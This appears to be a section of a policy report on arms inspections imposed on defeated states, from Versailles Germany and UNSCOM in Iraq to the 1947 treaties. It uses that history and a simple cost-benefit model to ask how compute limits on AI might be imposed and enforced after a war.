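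A threat to attack might encourage a government to accept inspections, but carrying it out can end them, as the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites did. If MAIM has a place in an arms-control agreement, it is probably as a last resort against a large project that other responses could not stop in time.

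## Inspecting a defeated state: Germany and Iraq

A state that has lost a war cannot bargain over access as the United States and the Soviet Union did. The victors of 1918 and 1991 gave their inspectors the right to go anywhere in Germany and Iraq, and threatened force when either country resisted. The inspectors got rid of large numbers of weapons in both countries and left each after about seven years. Germany was still breaking the rules when they left, but Iraq had very little left to hide.

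### Disarming Germany

Disarming Germany was not an Allied aim during the First World War. Tanner (1992), who edited a United Nations study of arms limits on defeated states, traces the policy to British electoral politics. Prime Minister David Lloyd George had campaigned on abolishing the conscript army, and a disarmed Germany would let him bring troops home. France wanted to keep Germany weak, by occupation if necessary. President Woodrow Wilson hoped that German disarmament would lead to disarmament everywhere. The three governments never settled whether the limits were a temporary penalty or a permanent restraint.

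The Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 volunteers. It fixed the number of divisions so that Germany could not use those men as the core of a much larger force. It dissolved the General Staff, which had planned Germany's wars, and banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and chemical weapons. Only factories that the Allies approved could make arms. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the French commander of the Allied armies, had also wanted to control military spending, but the negotiators left this out.

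Three Allied commissions, for the army, navy and air force, oversaw Germany's disarmament. The treaty, as quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, entitled them to go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they thought desirable. Germany had to destroy the surplus weapons itself while the inspectors watched. It also had to pay for the commissions, nearly 29 million gold marks according to the State Department's notes.

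Germany was supposed to declare its stocks, and the inspectors were to check the figures and then supervise the destruction of the surplus by the end of March 1920. But the treaty took effect only in January 1920, 14 months after the fighting stopped. By then the German army had demobilised and disposed of many weapons without Allied officers present. German officials and the inspectors argued for years about how many were already gone. The inspectors could count the weapons they found, but they had no reliable total to compare that count with. Tanner concludes that the Allies never established how many weapons Germany had.

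The treaty did not define "war material", which made the counting harder because inspectors had to decide case by case whether items such as sporting rifles fell under the limits. Germany also argued that a right to visit "as often as" the inspectors liked did not let them stay in a factory permanently. Foch overruled the objection, and the commission stationed eight officers in Essen, a centre of the arms industry.

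Many Germans blamed the inspectors for unemployment, because the commission closed factories while demobilised soldiers were looking for work. Local officials often obstructed the inspectors. At one plant in Saxony, the inspectors found 600 hidden barrels for 105-millimetre guns. In autumn 1924, crowds in Ingolstadt and Passau stoned the cars of Allied officers. Paramilitary groups were especially hard to disarm because regional governments such as Bavaria's supported them. The Allies eventually settled for taking the groups' weapons without disbanding them.

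The inspectors responded by paying informers, with money that the German government had to advance. A reward could not exceed 2.5 per cent of the value of the hidden material or 10,000 marks in any one case, and the commission paid only if it found something. Paying only for finds discouraged invented reports, but the cap limited what a well-placed informer could earn. If the cap was in paper marks and nobody raised it, inflation had reduced its value to less than one US dollar by early 1923.

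Despite these difficulties, the inspectors carried out 33,381 control missions in 39½ months of active inspection, or about 28 a day, by Tanner's count. He quotes a May 1922 *New York Times* report that Germany had destroyed nearly 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and over 13,000 aircraft.

### What Germany kept

In late 1924 and early 1925 the commission made more than 2,000 visits in a general inspection and found that Germany had complied in 95 per cent of cases. That figure gives every case the same weight. According to Tanner, the Allies' complaints were that the General Staff still existed, irregular forces were still training, the security police still had too many weapons, and arms factories had not fully converted to civilian work. A country that had destroyed 95 per cent of its rifles but kept its war planners could rearm much faster than one would expect from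 the percentage.

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920, continued staff planning and trained his 100,000 men as future leaders of a larger force. Little of this required objects that an inspector could seize. An officer could study tank warfare from a book, and a planning department could operate under another name.

The treaty also failed to restrain research, because it limited weapons but not spending on their development. For instance, it capped the displacement of new armoured ships at 10,000 tons but did not restrict the calibre of their guns. German engineers used new construction techniques to build fast, heavily armed "pocket battleships". British officials worried about these advances but did nothing to stop them.

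Germany did its most secret work abroad. The German army needed somewhere to test and train with forbidden weapons, and the Soviet Union was a willing partner because it needed military technology. German specialists worked on tanks at Kazan and on poison gas near Saratov, and German pilots trained at Lipetsk. Submarine crews trained in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland. The treaty barred Germans from going abroad for military training, but the inspectors had no right of access outside Germany. Even the German government did not know the full extent of its army's dealings with the Soviet Union.

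Tanner thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of Germany's secretly trained reserve. Even fully mobilised, it would have been smaller than the French army on active duty, and it had no heavy weapons. He considers the continued development and testing of new weapons more serious. The inspections therefore seem to have kept Germany's forces weak in the 1920s but left it able to design the next generation of weapons.

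### How Allied enforcement weakened

The Allies often disagreed about how to respond to German evasion. France wanted to punish it by occupying territory. Britain suspected France was using violations as a pretext to cripple Germany, and preferred diplomatic pressure. Because the United States had not ratified the treaty, French officers filled the posts meant for Americans. France held four of the nine votes on the army commission, so it needed only one more vote for a majority. In 1923 the Allies began to require unanimity, which gave Britain a veto and slowed the commission's work considerably.

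Threatening to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, did more for disarmament than occupying it. In 1921 the Allies warned that they would occupy the region unless Germany accepted their demands, and Germany visibly sped up its disarmament. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations, a separate part of the peace settlement. The German government responded with passive resistance, and disarmament inspections stopped for almost two years.

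In 1924, five years after the treaty, Chancellor Wilhelm Marx agreed to let the inspectors resume work, but he set conditions. According to the American magazine Time, he wanted a month's delay to let public anger subside, factories inspected first, and the general inventory of weapons left as late as possible.

After the general inspection, the Allies cited the remaining violations as a reason to keep troops in the northern Rhineland beyond the agreed date. But they soon had a stronger reason to stop pressing Germany, which accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties of December 1925 and joined the League of Nations in September 1926. Brigadier J. H. Morgan, a British member of the commission, later claimed that the Allies withdrew the inspectors in exchange for the Locarno treaties.

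In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* published allegations from German Social Democrats that the army had been making aircraft, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union. Soviet officials confirmed the story, but the Allies still agreed to withdraw the commission, which left on 31 January 1927. Foch announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's *Momentous Transition* said this was untrue and that Foch knew it, but argued that Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe. The League kept a right to investigate, but the experts who took over had no power to inspect sites.

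*German Disarmament After World War I* also attributes the decline of an initially effective effort to disagreements among the Allies and to German obstruction. By 1927 Britain and France had good reason to believe that Germany was cheating, but they valued their new relationship with Germany more than enforcing disarmament.

### Disarming Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out early the next year. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, any missile with a range above 150 kilometres, and all work on nuclear weapons. The ban covered research and factories as well as finished weapons. Iraq could keep its conventional forces, so these limits were much narrower than Germany's. The UN also kept Iraq under economic sanctions and made lifting the ban on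 its oil exports conditional on disarmament.

The IAEA took charge of nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Johan Molander, who took part in UNSCOM's work, describes its first year in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, the UNIDIR study edited by Tanner. Inspectors could enter any site, take samples and documents, interview staff and photograph the country from the air. The chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, could make decisions alone, so no government had a vote on where inspectors went.

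UNSCOM also had better technology than the inspectors in Germany. It used helicopters inside Iraq, and an American high-altitude aircraft photographed sites at its request. In July 1991 its New York office received evidence of undeclared missiles at a base. Inspectors reached the base within 48 hours, but the missiles turned out to be decoys.

Iraq had 15 days to declare its weapons, but its declaration was incomplete. In June 1991 Iraq tried to hide calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with magnets, by driving them around the country on lorries. Guards kept inspectors out of a barracks near Baghdad until the lorries had gone. UNSCOM's headquarters then directed the team to a site at Fallujah, where Iraqi security men fired warning shots as the inspectors chased the departing convoy. After a warning from the Security Council and a visit by senior UN officials, Iraq admitted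 it had been enriching uranium.

The inspectors depended heavily on knowing where to look. Molander credits the discovery of this programme to a human source, who explained samples and satellite photographs that analysts had not understood. Another tip led inspectors to documents on the design of a nuclear weapon. When they tried to leave with papers in September 1991, Iraqi forces held them in a Baghdad car park for four days.

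By the end of 1991, UNSCOM and the IAEA had completed 23 missions to about 120 sites in Iraq. They had uncovered three methods of enriching uranium, although the IAEA had regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites before the war.

The inspectors in Iraq did less well with biological weapons. In 1992 Molander thought that Iraq had made no major effort to conceal its chemical and biological programmes. But Iraq admitted only in July 1995 that it had produced germ weapons agents, after inspectors confronted it with evidence that it had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. The next month Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents and handed over a huge collection of documents. Inspectors with almost unlimited access had taken more than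 four years to establish that Iraq had made these weapons.

UNSCOM nevertheless got rid of a large arsenal. *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (Hatt, 2001) cites British government figures of 48 Scud missiles, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and 3,000 tonnes of ingredients for making them. Hatt, a British defence official who served as an UNSCOM commissioner, adds that this was more than the wartime bombing had destroyed.

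### The end of inspections and the search after 2003

International support for the inspections faded while Saddam Hussein was still in power. Molander had expected it to last as long as Saddam did, because few governments would want to defend him. Hatt lists several reasons for the decline: the permanent members of the Security Council disagreed, some countries wanted to trade with Iraq, people in the region sympathised with it, and many people elsewhere objected to the suffering that sanctions caused. Iraqi officials exploited these divisions.

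In 1998 Iraq stopped co-operating with the inspectors. They left in mid-December, just before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes, and Iraq refused to let them return. Reports then appeared that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on the Iraqi government. These reports made the inspections even harder to restore.

A new UN team, UNMOVIC, entered Iraq with the IAEA in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. The inspectors found no stocks of banned weapons, but they identified a type of missile that flew farther than 150 kilometres and had Iraq destroy about 70. American officials remained convinced that Iraq was hiding far more. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Security Council images of what he said were decontamination trucks at a chemical weapons site. *On-Site Inspections* reports that they were probably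 water trucks, which inspectors had already seen up close. The United States and its allies invaded the next month.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and had abandoned its biological weapons programme by 1996. Saddam Hussein had wanted to be able to restart some of this work once sanctions ended. Troops also found several thousand chemical shells and rockets in the years after the invasion, many of them badly corroded, but these dated from before 1991 and were not evidence of the active programmes that Washington had described.

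*On-Site Inspections* points out that the Survey Group had more time, resources and access than the UN inspectors but reached essentially the same conclusion. It also reports that Iraq had apparently dropped some illegal work for fear that inspectors would find it.

### Why Iraq could not convince others

Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence that could have cleared it. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many undeclared weapons without keeping adequate records. When it later claimed that these weapons no longer existed, inspectors could dig up fragments but could not match them to everything Iraq had made. The difference between estimated production and proven destruction became a list of "unaccounted for" weapons. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, objected that "you cannot say that, simply because something is unaccounted for, it exists".

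Iraq's earlier lies made this difference look sinister. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a state has a hidden stock, and inspectors who would find such a stock 70 per cent of the time find nothing. The government should then lower its estimate to

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2) ≈ 55 per cent

A second government that initially put the probability of guilt at 20 per cent would lower it to 7 per cent after the same clean inspection. That result would reassure it, but the first government would still believe that the state was probably guilty.

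Even informed observers made this mistake. In 2001 Hatt wrote that Iraq had worked from the start to keep as much of its capability as it could. This was a reasonable inference from Iraq's behaviour and was right about Saddam Hussein's ambitions, but it was a poor guide to what Iraq still had.

As early as 1992, Molander observed that governments supplying UNSCOM with intelligence readily accepted its discoveries but tended to disregard its negative findings and keep their own estimates. When governments do this, inspectors can raise suspicions much more easily than they can lower them.

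Iraq had reasons not to remove every doubt about its weapons. Saddam Hussein told American interrogators that he had feared looking weak to Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988. The reward for full disclosure was also uncertain, and a government has little reason to open its files if it expects punishment to continue regardless. In 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said she did not agree with countries that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction.

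### What would carry over to limits on AI

No victor is known to have imposed AI limits on a defeated state, so lessons have to come from weapons that inspectors could see and count. The need for an early baseline would probably apply most directly to AI. Victors could collect chipmakers' sales records before the inspectors arrived. They should also forbid the loser to move, destroy or wipe anything until inspectors could watch. The Security Council gave Iraq such an order in August 1991, after Iraq had already carried out much of the secret destruction.

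Work abroad would be easier to hide than it was in the 1920s. Germany needed airfields and testing grounds in the Soviet Union, but an AI team could rent computers in a friendly country without leaving home. Sending the earlier 70-billion-weight model, a 140-gigabyte file, would take about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Inspectors confined to the defeated state's territory would see little of this work. The settlement would have to require other countries to report large computing contracts with the defeated state's government and companies. Some might refuse, as the Soviet Union probably would have.

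The defeated state would also keep its experts. Inspectors can remove chips, but engineers who have trained one advanced model know how to train another, just as Germany's officers and designers kept their skills. Besides interviewing these engineers, the victors could offer them civilian jobs, as Western governments did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. However, a few engineers who secretly continued their research would be hard to find.

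A defeated state under a fixed compute cap would benefit even more from the passage of time than Germany did. Inspections lasted a little over seven years in Germany and slightly longer in Iraq before they broke down. If training efficiency triples every year, as assumed earlier, the cap would become 2,187 times looser in seven years. The victors would have to keep tightening it while, if the past is a guide, they were losing interest in enforcing it. Serge Sur notes in the conclusion to *From Versailles to Baghdad* that victors have often adopted such limits "for eternity" and seen them erode quickly.

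Inspectors' right to go anywhere is much less likely to carry over to military AI. The Allies could threaten Germany and Iraq because both were militarily weak and neither had nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state that lost a limited war over AI could refuse inspectors, and few victors would risk a nuclear exchange to get them into a data centre.

Inspectors would also lack the kind of physical evidence that helped them in Iraq, where they could dig up pieces of bombs and take samples from equipment. If the defeated state claimed to have erased a forbidden model, inspectors would have to rely on computer records and witnesses. But *On-Site Inspections* warns that seized files may contain defence plans or other secrets unrelated to compliance, and suggests that this may explain some of Iraq's resistance.

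Most defeated states would depend on foreign suppliers for advanced chips, whereas Germany in 1919 could make its own guns. Victors could therefore cut off the supply of chips, which would slowly reduce the loser's computing power even after the inspectors had left. The loser would still be able to train small models for drones.

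## Whether moderate or severe terms reduce the incentive to rebuild

Severe terms remove most of a defeated state's capability and impose heavy political or economic burdens. The state then has less to rebuild with, but also less to lose by rebuilding. Moderate terms cap the capability and leave the state in a position it can tolerate, so it has more reason to comply but also keeps more of the people and equipment it would need to cheat. Writers on both sides of the question usually begin with Germany after 1918.

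### The argument over Versailles

The economist John Maynard Keynes resigned from the British delegation to the peace conference and published *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* in 1919. He argued that Germany could not pay what the Allies wanted, especially after losing coalfields and merchant ships, and that forcing it to try would impoverish central Europe and lead to revenge. He was writing about economics, but his reasoning also applies to arms limits, because a country that gains little from a settlement has little reason to protect it.

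General Wilhelm Groener, Germany's defence minister until 1932, applied a similar argument to the military terms. Tanner cites a 1933 article in which Groener blamed the ban on conscription for driving young men into paramilitary groups, including the Nazis and the Stahlhelm, a veterans' league. The dates do not fit well, because veterans had founded the Stahlhelm six months before Germany signed the treaty. Tanner partly agrees with Groener. He thinks that seeing foreign officers inspect wherever they liked humiliated Germans, and that the political damage eventually outweighed any gain in security. German leaders also believed that the limits left them permanently open to Allied coercion.

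The historian Sally Marks rejected Keynes's account in *The Myths of Reparations* (1978). She argued that the Allies never expected to collect most of the 132 billion gold marks they demanded in 1921, and that Germany could have paid the rest but chose not to. If she is right, the terms failed because the Allies did not enforce them. The French economist Étienne Mantoux had earlier argued in *The Carthaginian Peace* (1946) that Germany spent far more on weapons in the 1930s than reparations would have cost.

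The timing of German rearmament supports Marks. Rearmament became open and rapid only after the Allies had withdrawn their inspectors, left the Rhineland and, in 1932, given up reparations. If severe terms alone had caused it, it should have slowed as the terms softened. Keynes's defenders can reply that resentment may outlast the terms that caused it.

Germany after 1945 is the strongest example for those who favour severe terms. The Allies occupied the whole country, dissolved its armed forces and left no German government to bargain with, and no secret army emerged. In 1918, by contrast, the German army marched home in good order, and the Ruhr's arms factories were intact.

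John Ikenberry, an American political scientist, puts less weight on how much the victor takes. In *After Victory* (2001), he argues that a victor can make its order last by accepting limits on its own power and giving weaker states a voice in common institutions. The German delegation of 1919 asked for something similar. According to Tanner, it offered to accept disarmament if Germany could join the League of Nations, if the other members cut their own forces and abolished conscription within two years, and if no foreigners supervised its disarmament. The Allies refused to negotiate. Tanner blames the failure of Versailles less on the imposed terms than on the other League members, who never disarmed although the treaty had presented German disarmament as a first step towards a general limit on arms.

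Germany's army continued its secret work in the Soviet Union even after Germany joined the League in 1926. Ikenberry's supporters can answer that Germany still lacked equal military rights. But the German offer of 1919 would have left the Allies with no inspectors, so they would have had to trust Germany to comply.

The terms of Versailles were severe and the Allies enforced them unevenly, so advocates of moderate terms and advocates of severe terms can both cite the treaty as evidence. The cases of other defeated states help show whether the severity or the uneven enforcement mattered more.

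### Earlier limits and the treaties of 1947

Philip Towle's *Enforced Disarmament* (1997) covers cases from the Napoleonic wars to Iraq. In 1808 Napoleon limited the Prussian army to 42,000 men, after taking about half of Prussia's territory and demanding a large indemnity. Prussia evaded the limit in small ways, but turned on him only in 1813, after he had lost most of his army in Russia. Britain, France and their allies imposed much milder terms on Russia in 1856, after the Crimean War. Russia had to give up its navy on the Black Sea but kept its army and its Baltic fleet. It renounced the limit in 1870, while France was losing a war against Prussia. The severe terms lasted five years and the milder ones 14, but both ended when a victor could no longer enforce them.

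The Allies' 1947 treaties with Italy, Hungary and Finland allow a closer comparison because they shared much of their wording. All three permitted larger armies relative to population than Versailles, which limited Germany to about 1.6 soldiers for every 1,000 people. The 1947 limits were about five for Italy, counting its military police, about seven for Hungary and about nine for Finland.

Italy's limits were close to what it had asked for. Its government had proposed an army of 236,000, and the treaty allowed 185,000 soldiers and 65,000 military police. Its forces were well below these ceilings at the time. The treaty still caused an outcry, because Italians objected to the whole settlement, including the loss of territory and the order to demolish border fortifications. They became more resentful in 1951, when Japan received a milder treaty.

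By June 1948 Italy was breaking 20 of the treaty's 27 military articles, according to an American embassy review cited in UNIDIR's study. The treaty allowed it 200 tanks and it had 463, though not all of them worked. About 116,000 police and finance guards also had military training that the treaty forbade. The embassy advised against making Italy comply, because the United States wanted the country strong enough to resist communism. In 1951 Washington pressed a hesitant Italian government to approve $400 million for rearmament as a condition of economic aid. That December, the United States, Britain and France declared the military limits obsolete.

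Hungary went much further over its limits, because another victor, the Soviet Union, wanted it to. It was allowed 65,000 soldiers but had 202,545 by 1952. In the early 1950s it also had between 200 and 500 aircraft, including forbidden bombers, against a limit of 90. UNIDIR's account attributes the build-up to Soviet policy and preparations for a war with Yugoslavia. Britain and the United States could do little about it, because the Soviet Union controlled Hungary and obstructed the body that was supposed to oversee the treaty.

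Finland came closest to keeping its limits, although its political terms were harsh. It lost about a ninth of its territory, paid reparations and had to lease a naval base near its capital to the Soviet Union. The treaty capped its armed forces at 41,900. Britain thought the cap covered everyone with military training, while the Soviet Union took a looser view. Finland applied it only to people serving at any one time. Over the years it trained a reserve of more than a million, about 530,000 of whom it could call up in a war. Neither Britain nor the Soviet Union formally protested.

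Finland also loosened the treaty's ban on guided missiles. In the early 1960s it argued that the drafters had meant long-range weapons like Germany's V-2, since defensive missiles had not existed in 1947. Britain agreed in 1962, on condition that Finland buy about as many missiles from Britain as from the Soviet Union. Finland bought air-to-air missiles from the Soviet Union and anti-tank missiles from Britain. It used the same method of reinterpretation in 1983 to buy a forbidden type of sea mine. In 1990 it declared the remaining limits void, except for the ban on nuclear weapons. Its military commander said at the time that the limits had not significantly hampered the armed forces.

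Tanner writes that because post-war limits are coercive, they cannot become lasting agreements. Finland is a partial exception. It had no say in its treaty but observed it for 43 years, though it interpreted the terms in its own favor.

### West Germany, Japan and Austria

The United States originally meant to keep Germany disarmed for decades. *Reversal of Policy* (Goldberg, 2012) describes how the American military began planning to arm West Germany as early as 1948, because it doubted that Western Europe could hold off a Soviet attack without German troops. President Harry Truman and Secretary of State Dean Acheson preferred to keep the country disarmed, but changed their minds in September 1950, after the invasion of South Korea raised fears of a similar attack in Germany. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955.

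West Germany accepted arms controls as part of the arrangement. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that it would not make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. He also gave up making long-range missiles, strategic bombers, most guided missiles, warships above 3,000 tons and submarines above 350 tons. An agency in Paris, with a staff of just over 50, checked that West Germany kept these promises. It also counted certain arms that all the continental members of the alliance held in Europe, so West Germany was not the only country inspected. Between 1968 and 1973 the agency carried out about 70 inspections a year across seven countries.

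West Germany could get its arms limits changed without breaking them. Its partners could relax the production bans on conventional weapons by a two-thirds vote if NATO's commander recommended it. German naval officers, who thought their allotted fleet was too small, took a less formal route and left a letter on a desk at the commander's headquarters. The letter described a mission that would justify a larger fleet, and he signed it about a month later.

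In his account of the controls in UNIDIR's study, Dankward Gerhold credits their success largely to Germany's wish to show that it was complying. France never ratified an agreement that would have strengthened the inspectors' legal powers, and from 1960 it ignored a rule requiring its partners to approve its nuclear stocks. The controls on German conventional weapons ended in 1986. When Germany reunited in 1990, it renewed its promise not to have nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and accepted a cap of 370,000 troops.

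Japan's 1951 peace treaty had no arms limits. Japan's constitution, which American occupation officials had drafted, already renounced war and the maintenance of armed forces. Tanner regards such a limit as a possible substitute for a treaty. But the United States was soon urging Japan to rearm, and Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida resisted its demands for a large army. Japan built up its forces slowly, under American protection, and for decades kept military spending at around 1 per cent of its national income.

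Austria regained its independence in 1955 under a treaty that banned guided missiles, among other weapons, and then declared itself neutral. Tanner's volume traces Austrian attempts to loosen the missile ban from 1964 to 1988. Like Finland, Austria waited until the end of the Cold War to reject all the limits.

### Separating the terms from everything else

| Defeated state | Military terms | Position afterwards | What became of the limits |
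|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919 | Small army; no tanks, military aircraft or submarines | No alliance with the victors; joined the League in 1926 | Secret evasion, then open rearmament in the 1930s |
| Italy, 1947 | Moderate army; no bombers or submarines | Joined NATO in 1949 | Western victors tolerated breaches, then dropped the limits |
| Hungary, 1947 | Moderate army; no bombers | Soviet troops and alliance | Hungary exceeded them with Soviet support |
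| Finland, 1947 | Moderate army; no missiles or bombers | Neutral, with a Soviet friendship treaty | Finland reinterpreted them, then dropped most in 1990 |
| West Germany, 1954 | Bans on making certain weapons | Joined NATO in 1955 | Partners relaxed them and ended the conventional controls in 1986 |
| Japan, 1951 | None in the treaty; constitutional limits | American alliance and bases | Japan rearmed slowly |
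| Austria, 1955 | No missiles or other special weapons | Neutral | Victors slowly accepted looser readings; Austria dropped most in 1990 |

Germany after 1919 is the only state in the table that began to rearm against the wishes of all the victors. It also had the most severe military terms, but the cases differed in other ways too. Italy, West Germany and Japan gained a powerful protector that shared their fear of the Soviet Union. Allied troops had occupied all of West Germany and Japan, where they replaced the governments and supervised new constitutions. These changes came so close together that nobody can tell how much each one contributed to the later peace.

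Italy and Hungary also show that a study would be wrong to count every breach of a treaty's limits as rearmament out of resentment. Their treaties set similar limits, and both states exceeded them because a victor wanted stronger allies. Italy's government was reluctant to spend the money.

Finland and Austria provide the best evidence for moderate terms because, unlike Italy, neither joined a victor's alliance. Both kept enough military strength to feel able to defend themselves, and found lawful or at least tolerated ways to adapt when technology changed. But they were small countries close to Soviet power, and might have complied under harsher terms too.

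The good outcomes after 1945 also depended on the victors' commitments. Goldberg argues that American officials had to promise repeatedly to keep troops in Europe, to deter the Soviet Union and to protect Germany's neighbours from a German revival. France and the smaller countries could accept a rearmed Germany partly because American soldiers stayed. After the First World War, by contrast, the United States declined to ratify the Treaty of Versailles, and a promised American guarantee to France lapsed.

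### What statistical studies measure

Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) measured how long 48 ceasefires in wars between states after 1945 lasted. Stronger agreements lasted longer, even after she allowed for how difficult each peace was to keep. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions all seemed to help.

In *Making and Keeping Peace*, Werner and Yuen (2005) agree that such measures can help but argue that the right terms may matter more. Peace is precarious if either side believes that another war would bring better terms. They found that ceasefires made under pressure from outsiders were significantly more likely to fail, while those that followed a consistent run of battle results lasted longer. This suggests judging severity against the balance of power. Harsh terms after a clear defeat may hold better than mild ones that an outsider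 forces on two undefeated armies. But terms that match the balance of power at first can stop matching it if the loser recovers, as Germany did.

Two further studies appear to support firm terms. Stephen Quackenbush and Jerome Venteicher (2008) studied military disputes between states from 1816 to 2001 and found that peace lasted longer after one side imposed a settlement than after the parties negotiated one. Nigel Lo, Barry Hashimoto and Dan Reiter (2008) examined ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 and found that peace lasted longer when foreigners had replaced the government of a defeated state.

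All four studies measure renewed conflict rather than rearmament. A state that rebuilt for 15 years without fighting would count as a success until it attacked. A state can also go back to war with the weapons it already has.

Comparing outcomes is also difficult because victors tend to impose the harshest terms on the states they fear most. Suppose there are 100 defeated states, 20 of them dangerous. Under moderate terms, 50 per cent of the dangerous states and 10 per cent of the others would rebuild. Severe terms would cut both rates by a fifth, to 40 and 8 per cent. The victors impose severe terms on 16 of the dangerous states and eight of the others, and moderate terms on the rest. About 29 per cent of the states under severe terms then rebuild, compared with 12 per cent of those under moderate terms. This comparison makes severe terms appear to encourage rebuilding, although in this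 example they reduce it in both groups.

The bias can also make severe terms look more effective than they are. A victor can usually impose terms or replace a government only after a crushing victory, when the loser is too weak to fight again soon, so the long peace that follows may come from that weakness rather than from the settlement. Crushing victories are also less common than the example of 1945 suggests. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended short of total military victory, so most victors will have to choose terms for a state that could still fight.

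Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model concerns renewed war, but part of it applies here. In their model, a state can accept a settlement and then use what it received to fight for more, so peace holds only if the settlement itself gives each side a reason to keep it.

### A model of the decision to rebuild

Let *S* be the value to the defeated state of living with the settlement, *C* the cost of rebuilding, *B* the value of succeeding and *p* the chance of success. If the state complies, it has *S*. If it rebuilds, it pays *C* and gets *B* if it succeeds. Assume that it gets nothing if it fails, because the victors then withdraw whatever the settlement gave it. It can expect *pB* − *C*, so rebuilding pays if

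*p* > (*S* + *C*) ÷ *B*

The table uses illustrative values, with *B* at 100. The last column changes one assumption, so that a state that fails loses only the cost of trying and returns to the settlement. Rebuilding is then worthwhile if *p* is above *C* ÷ (*B* − *S*).

| Terms | *S* | *C* | Chance of success needed if failure ends the settlement | Chance needed if failure restores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
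| Moderate | 60 | 15 | 75% | 38% |
| Severe | 20 | 35 | 55% | 44% |
| Severe, with much costlier rebuilding | 20 | 60 | 80% | 75% |

A higher figure means a weaker incentive to rebuild. Both sets of severe terms reduce the settlement's value by 40. In the second row, they add only 20 to the cost of rebuilding, so the state has more reason to try than under moderate terms, because rebuilding is worthwhile at a lower chance of success. In the third row, they add 45 and deter slightly better than moderate terms. Severe terms deter rebuilding better than moderate ones only if they add more to its cost than they take from the settlement's value.

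The last column shows that moderate terms also need enforcement. They deter rebuilding because the state has something to lose, so they deter poorly if the victors take nothing away after catching a breach. Generous terms with no penalty for breaches give the worst result in the table.

Inspections work mainly by lowering *p*. Suppose inspectors hold *p* to 40 per cent and it rises to 70 per cent once they leave. If failure would end the settlement, rebuilding is not worthwhile under any of the terms while the inspectors are there. After they leave, it is worthwhile under the terms in the second row but not under the moderate ones. This matters because inspectors left Germany and Iraq after about seven years. However, this comparison assumes that *p* is the same under both settlements. Moderate terms leave the state with more factories and trained staff, and if these raised *p* to 80 per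 cent, the state would have reason to rebuild under moderate terms as well.

Ikenberry's argument applies to *B* as well as *S*. A government that fears attack will value weapons more. If insecurity raises *B* to 150, the chance of success needed under moderate terms falls from 75 to 50 per cent. A credible security guarantee would raise the required chance again without any change to the arms limits. American protection may have had this effect in West Germany and Japan.

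Nobody can measure these values, and the model treats a state as one decision-maker. In the 1920s, German ministers gained trade and diplomatic standing from better relations with the Allies. The officers who did the secret work had lost their careers and their General Staff, and they gained much less. A settlement may therefore fail if it satisfies most of the country but offers nothing to the people who know how to rebuild.

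### Applying the model to AI

Little seems to have been written about AI limits imposed on a defeated state. The MIRI draft and the studies by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart all assume that states join an agreement by choice. Applying the model to AI is therefore speculative, but some likely effects are fairly clear.

Rebuilding AI would probably cost less than rebuilding a fleet, because the state would keep its engineers, and the cost would keep falling as training became more efficient. Suppose compute makes up half of *C* at the start and its cost falls by two-thirds each year, while the other half stays the same. The table shows how this changes the chance of success the state would need.

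| Time since the settlement | Moderate terms | Severe terms with much costlier rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 75% | 80% |
| After one year | 70% | 60% |
| After two years | 68% | 53% |

The severe terms deter rebuilding better at first, but they lose their advantage within a year because they depend on the cost of training, which is falling. The moderate terms depend mostly on the value of the settlement, which cheaper training does not reduce.

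Dependence on foreign chips, by contrast, raises *C*, because a state that cannot make advanced chips has to smuggle them, rent them abroad or build its own industry. Victors could refuse to sell the state any advanced chips, which would make rebuilding expensive but also give the state a strong reason to develop its own or find a friendly supplier, as the German army found a partner in the Soviet Union. Alternatively, they could sell it chips for declared civilian data centres and stop if it cheated. This raises *S*, because the state would lose a useful supply if caught. It also gives the state hardware that it could divert, so the victors would need inspectors in those data centres.

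A broad ban would take away civilian AI as well. If hospitals, banks and factories elsewhere came to rely on large models, a country without them would fall behind, and its people might blame the settlement as Italians blamed theirs. Suppose a ban on all large models lowered *S* from 60 to 35 and raised *C* from 15 to 30. The chance of success the state needed to justify rebuilding would drop from 75 to 65 per cent, so the ban would make rebuilding more attractive. A narrower rule that allowed commercial models but prohibited training on weapons data would do the country much less harm. It would also be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to examine the data as well as count chips.

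Neither kind of compute limit works well against small models for drones. These models need so little compute that restricting large data centres would hardly make this capability harder to rebuild, but it would still lower the value of the settlement. Victors mainly worried about autonomous drones would do better to limit the number of armed aircraft instead of restricting data centres.

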